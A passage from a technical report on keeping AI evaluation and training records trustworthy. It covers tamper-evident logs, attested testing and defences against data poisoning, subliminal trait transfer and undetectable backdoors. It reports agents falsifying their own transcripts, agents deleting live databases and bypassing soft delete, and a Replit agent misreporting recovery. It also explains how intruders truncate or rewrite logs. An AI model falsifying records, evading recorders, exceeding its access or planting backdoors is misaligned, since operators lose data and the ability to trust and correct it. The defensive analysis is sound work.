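5. It reads the artefact's digest from the registry's reply.
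6. It returns the digest and the full address, which go into EvalHub's own results and into MLflow.

Anyone who requests the artefact by its digest gets the same bytes or an error. EvalHub also gives the artefact a readable tag computed from the job and benchmark identifiers. The tag makes the artefact easier to find, but a registry can usually move a tag to a different artefact, so an auditor should use the digest.

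Red Hat calls the result a "signed OCI artifact", but none of the six steps signs anything. The digest shows that the results haven't changed since the upload, but not who uploaded them. Red Hat does suggest copying the address into a signed software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Whoever releases the product would then sign that list, after the test is over.

A digest may exist only in databases that administrators can edit, where an intruder could replace it along with the results. The company can prevent this by sending each digest to an outside party as soon as the test ends.

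Taking the digest from the registry's reply is also risky, because a dishonest registry could alter the results as they arrive and return the digest of the altered version. EvalHub can detect this by computing the digest before the upload and comparing it with the one the registry returns, if its upload program doesn't already do so.

Red Hat's sample command for checking a download would report genuine results as altered. It compares the digest in the address with the hash of the results file, but in the OCI format that digest is the hash of the artefact's manifest. An early version of EvalHub uploaded nothing and returned a dummy digest, so a digest in an old record may not match any stored file.

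NVIDIA's *Publishing Recipe Evidence* describes how a contributor runs checks on a computing cluster, then uploads the results and signs them through Sigstore. NVIDIA states that the signature ties the recorded result to the signer but does not prove that a particular cluster existed. A signed evaluation record has the same limit, since the signer could have made up the test.

According to Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub*, EvalHub runs each test in one container and keeps the registry's credentials in a second container, which uploads the results. Code in the test container, which may come from the user, therefore can't steal the credentials. But the second container uploads whatever the test container gives it, so a faulty or malicious test program can still store a false result. EvalHub also accepts pre-recorded responses in place of a live model, and a digest of those responses doesn't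 identify the model that produced them.

### Recording outside the model's reach

Wijk and colleagues reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had falsified some records of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. As far as the investigators could tell, the falsification was always small in scale. OpenAI had selected nearly all of the 1,300 transcripts for their links to the July incident, so the rate across all its agents' transcripts could be much lower.

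If an agent can edit the transcript on the machine where it is working, hashing and signing the file when the run ends does not make the transcript reliable. The laboratory's signature will still verify years later even if the agent falsified the transcript before it was signed, and it may make people more willing to trust the false version. Signing every minute would give the agent less time to change old entries, but would not stop it from adding false ones.

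The laboratory therefore has to make the record somewhere the agent can't write. One way is to send every request from the agent to its tools through a recorder on a separate machine. The recorder saves the request, passes it on, saves the reply and returns it. The agent can still send misleading requests, but it has no login on the recorder and can't change what the recorder has saved.

A recorder like this captures only what passes through it. If an agent starts a program that contacts twenty websites, the recorder may capture only the command that started the program. The laboratory can also log network traffic where it leaves the agent's machine and compare the two logs. To avoid detection, an agent would then have to tamper with both logs consistently.

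Keeping the recorder on a separate machine provides little protection if the team whose bonus depends on the score also administers the recorder. A developer could have another department or an outside auditor run it instead.

### Logs that protect their own past

An intruder or a capable agent might still take over the recorder. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log whose earlier entries remain protected when this happens (*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*; journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, 1999).

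The recorder and a trusted machine, such as an auditor's server, begin with the same secret key A₁. For each entry j, with data Dⱼ, the recorder computes:

- Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Dⱼ), a digest that depends on this entry and all earlier ones
- Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), a message authentication code made with the current key
- Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), the key for the next entry

It then destroys Aⱼ. Anyone can compute the next key from the current one, but finding the previous key would mean reversing the hash function. (In the full design, the recorder also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ. An intruder then can't read earlier entries, which is useful if they contain secret test questions.)

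Suppose the log of a short safety test should have five entries:

1. The run starts, with the checkpoint's digest.
2. The model refuses the first dangerous request.
3. The model complies with the second request, which is a failure.
4. The model refuses the third request.
5. The run ends, with one failure in three.

An intruder takes over the recorder just after the third entry and wants to change that entry from a failure to a refusal. To make a new code for the changed entry, the intruder needs A₃, but the recorder now holds A₄ and A₃ no longer exists on the machine. The auditor still has A₁ and can compute A₂ and A₃, so the auditor will find that the old code doesn't match the changed entry.

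The intruder can write anything in the fourth and fifth entries, because A₄ is on the machine and A₅ is H(A₄). They could end the log with a false summary showing no failures, and the summary's codes would be correct. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. An auditor who learns that someone broke in on Tuesday afternoon should disregard everything the recorder wrote from then on.

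The auditor also has to check every code. Schneier and Kelsey let an auditor confirm the whole log by checking only the last code, reasoning that it covers all the earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik showed in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that this is unsafe if the log is still on the compromised machine. In the example, the intruder can change the third entry, recompute Y₃, Y₄ and Y₅, and make valid codes Z₄ and Z₅ with the keys they have. Only Z₃ is wrong, so an auditor who checks just Z₅ would accept the altered log.

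The protection also depends on the recorder destroying its old keys. If a nightly backup contains A₁, an intruder who finds it can compute every later key and rewrite the entire log. The auditor also knows A₁ and could do the same, so, as is usual with shared keys, the log isn't proof to a third party who suspects the auditor. Ma and Tsudik describe versions that use digital signatures instead.

The digest and code add 64 bytes to each entry if each is 256 bits long. Ma and Tsudik consider this too much for a medical implant, but it adds only 64 megabytes to an evaluation log with a million entries.

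### Cutting off the end

The intruder in the example could more simply delete the third entry and switch off the recorder. The two remaining entries have valid codes, and the log looks as if the machine crashed after the first refusal. The intruder can't delete the failure and then continue the log, because a replacement third entry would need A₃. But cutting the log short may be enough to hide a bad result.

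Schneier and Kelsey argue that the trusted machine will detect deleted entries the next time the recorder contacts it. Ma and Tsudik reply that it won't detect a missing end unless it has the log's expected length. Each side seems right about a different case. When a log finishes normally, the recorder writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so nobody can shorten the log and still have a valid closing entry. When a log has no closing entry, an auditor can't tell whether someone deleted the end or the recorder crashed.

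The auditor therefore needs to learn the length from another source. If the recorder sends its latest entry number and digest to the auditor after every 100 entries, an intruder can cut off at most the last 99 without being noticed. Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as a trade-off, with more frequent reports from machines that are more likely to be attacked. Writing entries at a fixed rate would also reveal that the last entries are missing, but Ma and Tsudik object that events in most systems occur at irregular times.

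Several recorders can also protect one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that each machine regularly send its latest digest to others, which write it into their own logs. If a second recorder has saved Y₃ from the example and the first recorder's log arrives with only two entries, the auditor will find that Y₃ matches neither and know that something is missing.

Ma and Tsudik's own solution is to combine all the codes into one. After each entry, the recorder merges the new code into a running total and erases both the separate code and the old total. In the example, the intruder finds a single total that covers all three entries. To make a log with only the first two pass verification, the intruder would need the earlier total, which the recorder has erased. The disadvantage is that a reader must check the entire log to verify even one entry.

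None of these methods stops an intruder from deleting the log. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires write-once storage, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

### Tests inside protected hardware

An auditor can use a protected log only if they are allowed to see what is in it. A model developer may refuse to show its weights to the auditor, while the auditor may want to keep the test items secret so that the developer can't train on them. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running the test in a trusted execution environment, which neither side can look into:

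1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its data.
2. The protected machine starts from a public software image and creates a new key pair. It publishes an attestation that includes the image's measurements and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the weights and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the protected machine can read them.
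4. The machine hashes the weights, the test program and the data. It runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the submitted code from interfering with the measurements.
5. The machine outputs one overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to the three digests, and publishes both in a transparency log.

A third party can check the hardware maker's signature and confirm that a model with a particular digest received a particular score on a test with a particular digest, without seeing the weights or the test items. They can also rebuild the public software image and inspect it.

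In an optional last stage, customers send questions to a model in another protected machine. The machine starts only if the model's digest matches the one in the log, and each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the earlier score. This prevents a company from testing a cautious model and then selling access to a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which they compressed to four bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the cost with that of ordinary machines:

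| Machine | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Unprotected, four cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Unprotected, eight cores, same hourly price as the protected one | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| Unprotected graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

The protected test cost 2.2 times as much as the same test on four unprotected cores, and about 48 times as much as on a graphics processor. The paper's own figure of 21.7 matches the cost of the unprotected cores relative to the graphics processor. A test that produces 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the prototype and a little over eight minutes on the graphics processor.

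Most of this difference comes from using an ordinary processor, since the protection reduced speed by only about 10% on the same number of cores. The protection still doubled the cost, mainly because it required a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics processors with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected test.

Compression also makes the test score weaker evidence about the model being sold. The protected model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The design lets a developer prove that the tested model is a compressed copy of the one it sells, and relies on the copy's score as a good approximation of the original's. But the gap of 7.5 percentage points, even if a shorter context limit caused part of it, suggests that a company should test the version its customers will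 use.

The third party must also trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is the cloud company. Running the test on several makers' hardware lets each reader choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights and the test items. Researchers have recovered attestation keys from some processors by tampering with the hardware. Because only one overall score leaves the machine, nobody can later check whether the test program graded the individual answers correctly.

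Schnabl and colleagues leave denial of service out of their threat model, so if the machine's operator stops a test before it publishes a score, the log will have no entry for that test.

### Runs that nobody reports

Anyone who can discard results can make a poor model look good without falsifying anything. Suppose a model passes a certain safety test only one time in five, because its answers vary from run to run. If its developer runs the test ten times and publishes only a pass, the chance of having at least one pass to publish is:

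1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The published record could be entirely genuine, with a valid signature and a complete transcript.

The remedy is to register each run before it starts. The developer sends an outside party a run number and the digests of the checkpoint, the test and the settings. Afterwards, the developer must supply either a result or an explanation for every run number. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

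EvalHub partly implements such a system. Its server stores each job as "pending" before the test starts, and by default it keeps cancelled jobs in the database for later audits. But a user with permission to delete jobs can choose a "hard delete", which permanently removes the record. Requests for that job then return a "not found" error, as they normally would for a job that never existed. An outside party that received the job's details at the start would still know that it had existed.

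Consecutive numbers make gaps easy to see. If the outside party has runs 1 to 12 and the developer supplies results for only ten of them, two are missing. The reader can then work out how much the missing runs might matter. With n registered runs, f reported failures and m missing results, the true share of failures is between:

f ÷ n and (f + m) ÷ n.

If one of the ten reported runs failed, the failure rate is between 1 in 12 and 3 in 12, depending on the two unreported runs. The developer may have an innocent explanation for the missing results, such as a power cut, but the reader can't narrow the range without those results or a new test.

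A developer could test privately until it finds settings that give a pass, then register one official run with those settings. Registration wouldn't reveal the earlier runs. An outside party could detect them only if it controlled something that every run needs, such as the secret test items.

A second, independent record can show how much is missing from the first. Wijk and colleagues had both the agents' transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, which helped them estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' containers reset and wiped their recent history. The comparison couldn't show what the agents had done in the missing parts.

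To recover missing entries, a laboratory needs a copy made before the loss and kept under a separate login. A recorder that sends each entry to a second site immediately might lose a few seconds of a run, while one that uploads only the finished file could lose the whole run.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to automatically log events while they operate. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties haven't yet taken effect, and they cover a system's everyday use rather than tests before its release.

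The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to include test logs in their technical documentation, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Suppliers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate those models and document their attempts to make the models misbehave.

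None of these provisions explicitly requires safeguards against alteration, such as digests or write-once storage. The Act's general cybersecurity rules might cover some tampering, but a supplier could probably meet the signing requirement with an ordinary signature on a report written after the test. Red Hat cites the Act as one reason companies need tamper-evident and independently verifiable records. This is good engineering advice, but the Act does not explicitly require such records.

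American securities rules are stricter. They require brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with an audit trail that lets someone recreate the original after a change.

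## Harm done by components with valid credentials

A valid signature shows that an authorised writer produced a file, so it does not protect against harm caused by that writer. The writer may be an employee, a program or an AI model, and may act deliberately or by mistake. The table lists five components of a typical training project and the harm each can do with its normal permissions.

| Component | Ordinary job | Harm that leaves every digest and signature valid |
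|---|---|---|
| Data generator | Writes training examples and signs the manifest | Includes poisoned examples, or examples that pass on a hidden trait |
| Loader | Reads the corpus and feeds examples to the trainer | Feeds in unaltered examples in a harmful order, or skips some |
| Trainer | Adjusts the weights and signs each checkpoint | Plants a backdoor, or spoils the run and signs the result |
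| Evaluator | Tests the model and signs the record | Signs a false score, as in the previous section, or leaves out a failed run |
| Deletion job | Removes files that nobody needs | Removes the only good checkpoint |

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Someone with permission to add documents to a corpus may need to add very few to poison a model trained on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words).

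A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger phrase appears in its prompt, and then produces gibberish. This is a different sense of denial of service from the one used so far, because the checkpoint arrives intact and on time but the model is useless to anyone whose prompt contains the trigger.

The researchers measured the perplexity of the models' output, which is high for gibberish, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

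Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of this length. One employee could hardly add that many without anyone noticing, but could add 250 much more easily.

Spot checks are a weak defence against 250 poisoned documents. If documents in the largest corpus average 1,000 tokens, it contains about 260 million of them. A team that inspected a million at random would have only a 62% chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones. Automatic filters can scan every document and would probably catch long runs of random tokens, but they might miss a backdoor that used ordinary sentences.

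The success of fine-tuning attacks also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The study did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. It is also unclear whether more complicated behaviour would require more documents.

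### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Many developers now train models on text written by other models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait that it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
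2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

A reviewer who reads every line of this corpus will see only numbers. The trait passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example.

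Later experiments transferred more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

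In the chess test, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which an ordinary text corpus doesn't contain. The French backdoor also transferred when students were trained on the numbers alone, but that test used a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. An attacker limited to plain text may therefore need far more data.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the introductory prompt. After one round of training, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its usual prompt and in 12.9% without it.

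These limits are less reassuring in light of *Phantom Transfer* (2026), in which Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests as briefly as possible. They then removed every answer in which a filter or another model detected the target. The remaining answers looked merely concise, yet training on them changed student models from other families. In one set of tests, a Qwen model named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, a Llama model in 74% and a newer Gemma model in 6%. Students trained on clean versions of the data never named him.

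None of the eleven data-level defences tested reliably stopped the attack, even when the defender knew the target and the method. One of these defences used another model to paraphrase every answer. The attack requires control over much of the dataset, since its success depended on the share of poisoned examples. The threat therefore comes mainly from whoever runs the data generator, whereas almost any contributor could supply 250 poisoned documents.

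Changes to training may help, but the evidence conflicts. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained students with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty started strong and fell to zero during training. For students trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems, it reduced the average increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. These students still gained 22.2 points on a mathematics test, compared with 23.0 without the penalty.

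Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that penalties and other limits on how far training can change a model made the transfer stronger. They suggest that transfer peaks at a level of restriction that depends on the task. Both results could be right if Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty was beyond that peak, but a developer would have to test for the trait to find out whether a penalty is beyond it, which is difficult when nobody knows what the trait is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing preventive methods, such as adding the teacher's instruction to the training examples, have the same problem.

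### Harmful orders of unaltered data

A data loader can damage a model without adding or changing any data. The weights change after each minibatch, so the order of the examples affects the result, and developers normally shuffle them. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) tested attacks that choose the order instead, for example by sorting examples from those the model predicts worst to those it predicts best. In one setting, this left an image classifier with about 31% accuracy on new images, roughly 60 percentage points below normal. Across settings, the drop ranged from less than 2 points to almost 80.

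The experiments used small classifiers and are now five years old. They show that a corpus digest does not verify the order in which a model trains on the data, but it is unclear how much damage an attacker could do to a large language model this way. A sudden loss of accuracy would be easy to notice, so the developer would probably lose computing time rather than release a bad model.

This attack is unusually easy to remedy because the project can fix the order of the training data before training starts. Choi and colleagues do this with a seed derived from the corpus, and an auditor can re-run a few segments of training to check that the data loader followed that order.

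### Backdoors that nobody can find

Whoever trains a model controls more than the data, and can hide a backdoor better than someone who only supplies examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but secretly sells applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

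They define such a backdoor with two algorithms. One trains the model h̃ and produces a secret key, bk. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′, such that:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the model's answer is either 1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model.

In the simpler construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in unimportant details of the form, such as the last digits of the loan amount. A valid signature changes the model's answer. The bank can test the model on as many forms as it likes, but to find one that reveals the backdoor, it would have to forge a signature, which is hard for the same mathematical reason that a signed checkpoint is hard to forge. However, someone who examined the model's internals might notice the check.

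The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, and changes only the random numbers that the method starts from. These numbers contain a pattern known to the company but appear random to everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that finding the backdoor would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar construction relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem.

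The proofs for this stronger construction cover two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. They rule out a general guarantee that inspecting a finished model will reveal every backdoor, but they do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

The bank could prevent this particular attack by choosing the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company used them. Independent parties could also choose them together. But such proofs are still very slow, and the bank must know enough to specify the method.

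An attacker who can supply only training data has more difficulty hiding a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Such an attack works only if ordinary training can learn the rule for recognising the trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters supported this. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, which can be very hard to obtain before an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs around a secret key.

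### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model without knowing whether it has one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands without seeing the germs. Their method builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, but is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

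- 27 + 60 = 87
- 45 − 60 = −15, which becomes 85
- 87 + 85 = 172, which becomes 72

The 60s cancel, so the answer is correct if all three results are. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted only the result for 27 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks for it.

The researchers extended the idea to models whose correct answers closely follow certain mathematical rules, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The user only needs to send inputs to the model and assumes nothing about how the supplier built it. But the method only works for tasks with this structure. Nobody knows such rules for judging whether an essay is good or advice is safe, so the method does not yet help with language models. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence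 that such techniques could eventually work for models in everyday use.

### The ByteDance intern

On 19 October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern on its advertising technology team had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of one of the team's research projects, as quoted by Futurism. According to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, the company had dismissed the intern in August. The company said the interference had not affected its formal commercial projects, online business or large models.

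According to rumours on social media and in the press, the interference affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost over 10 million dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) presents the 10 million figure as fact in its headline. DIGIT reports that ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", which leaves open the possibility of a smaller loss.

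Lv reports in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that ByteDance confirmed the use of malicious code and said the research project was unaffected. Futurism quotes a narrower statement, which does not say that the project itself escaped harm.

The public accounts don't describe exactly how the intern interfered. If the intern changed the training code, signing the checkpoints would not have helped, because the trainer would have produced damaged weights and signed them as usual. Signing the code would have helped only if someone else had to approve the intern's changes before the training machines ran them.

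### Agents that delete live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held business data, but a training project could give an agent the same rights over its corpus and checkpoints.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and developed a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data. Masad's post, as NDTV quotes it, does not address that claim.

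The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the database, but in posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the recovery function had worked. A user who accepted the agent's false answer could have lost the data permanently. An operator should check the backups directly instead of asking the component that deleted the data.

A more serious case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The published accounts rely mainly on posts by its founder, Jer Crane. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with login details while working on a test system. It found an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad rights over the company's cloud storage. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database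 and its backups.

Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent deleted the data in nine seconds and that the newest surviving copy was three months old. The company rebuilt bookings made after that copy from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless asked, but they were only text in a prompt, and the storage service would have carried out the deletion for anyone with the token the agent used.

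Other reports of data loss appeared in 2026. The Russian site SecurityLab reported in July that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only some of the data. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions a developer who lost a system with two and a half years of records. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns video files on a production server. These reports show that such losses happen, but not how often, since agents that work without incident rarely make the news.

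### Separate rights to write and delete

PocketOS's agent didn't need permission to delete live storage. A training project can usually give each component much narrower permissions. The loader only needs to read the corpus. The trainer needs to add checkpoints but not remove them, and a separate deletion job can remove old checkpoints but not create anything. Under these rules, a faulty or malicious trainer can still produce bad checkpoints but can't destroy the good ones.

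Permission to write new files must not include permission to overwrite existing ones. A training job that can replace last week's checkpoint with an empty file can destroy it as effectively as by deleting it. The store therefore has to either reject writes to existing file names or keep the earlier version whenever a file changes.

The main drawback of letting a trainer add files but not delete them is the extra storage it can use. Suppose a run saves a 40-gigabyte checkpoint every hour for 30 days. If the deletion job stops working, the trainer can't delete old checkpoints itself, and by the end the 720 checkpoints take up 28.8 terabytes. The trainer can also fill the store until nobody else can save anything, so each component needs a storage limit.

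Giving each component separate rights does not prevent it from adding bad content. A data generator that only has permission to add files can still add 250 poisoned documents. The project can keep new data separate until someone has checked it, but such checks have the weaknesses already described.

### Approval and delay

A project can require two people to approve certain actions. This would stop an intern from changing shared training code alone, or someone with one stolen login from erasing an archive, provided the second person examines the request before approving it. If each reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred.

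Two copies of the same AI model should not count as two reviewers, because they are likely to misunderstand a request in the same way and may share a trait from their training. If one misses a harmful request, the other probably will too.

Approval takes people's time. A team that had to approve the removal of each of the 720 checkpoints would soon stop reading the requests. Approval is better reserved for unusual actions, such as deleting the last copy of a file or changing the deletion rules. Either reviewer can also block a legitimate request, which may matter if the law sets a deadline for erasing someone's data.

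Delaying deletion, as described earlier for archives, would have prevented most of the harm to PocketOS, since the company noticed the loss almost immediately. For the hourly checkpoints above, a seven-day delay would mean keeping up to 168 unwanted files, or about 6.7 terabytes. But a delay helps only if the agent can't bypass it, and Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the PocketOS agent bypassed a "soft delete" feature of this kind. Write-once storage prevents such a bypass but has other drawbacks.

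Neither two-person approval nor a month's delay would reveal a trait hidden in training data. Two people can in good faith approve a file of random-looking numbers that carries the trait, and the trait will be no easier to see a month later.

### Making the data again

In independent regeneration, a second component produces the same data separately. It works best for steps that should always give the same result, such as removing duplicate documents from a corpus. Two teams run the step on separate machines and compare digests of the results. If one machine has added or removed documents, the digests will differ, so an attacker would need to control both. This roughly doubles the computation for the step and requires both teams to use exactly the same settings, which was the difficulty with compressed models. The comparison would not detect poison already in the original documents, because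 it would appear in both results.

Text written by a language model normally varies from run to run, so two honestly generated versions will have different digests. The project can instead discard a suspect generator's answers and have another model answer the original requests. Experiments by Draganov and colleagues suggest that replacing the answers works much better than paraphrasing them. The paraphrased data still carried the hidden preference, but data generated from the same requests without the secret instruction did not.

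The replacement model could have a hidden trait of its own, so a project might collect answers from several unrelated models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method by Narang and colleagues that uses several datasets for the same task and prevents the final system from expressing a trait that only a minority of them carry. The method doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset, and it fails if most of the datasets come from models with the same trait. The project also has to generate each extra dataset.

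If another team repeated a whole training run to guard against a dishonest trainer, the repeat would cost as much as the original. Fixing the random numbers in advance and using the partial audits described earlier is usually more realistic.

### Error, compromise and misalignment

A component may cause harm because it makes an error, because an attacker has compromised it, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operator did not intend. A misaligned model resembles an intern who sabotages a project, since both misuse rights that the organisation gave them.

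A confirmation step is often enough to prevent an error. The PocketOS agent might well have stopped if the storage service had displayed a warning that the volume held live data. An intruder with the same token would have confirmed the request anyway. To stop an intruder or a misaligned agent, the store has to refuse the request under a rule that the requesting component cannot change.

To clean up after a compromise, the operator can revoke the stolen credentials, reinstall the component from a trusted copy and reject anything it signed after the break-in. These steps don't fix a misaligned model, because new credentials give it the same rights again and a trusted copy has the same weights. There may also be no earlier date when its work was sound, so the operator has to recheck or replace everything it produced, including data used to train other models.

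Errors can also repeat if many copies of a model share the same mistaken assumption, but a model that makes a mistake doesn't usually try to hide it. A misaligned agent might falsify its records or wait until nobody is watching, so the operator needs a separate recorder like the one described for evaluations.

It is often hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Replit's agent gave Lemkin a false answer about recovery, and Fortune reports that he thought it might have made up the answer or not known the options. PocketOS's agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and a misaligned model could write the same thing. The operator should suspend the agent's permission to delete until an investigation finds the cause.
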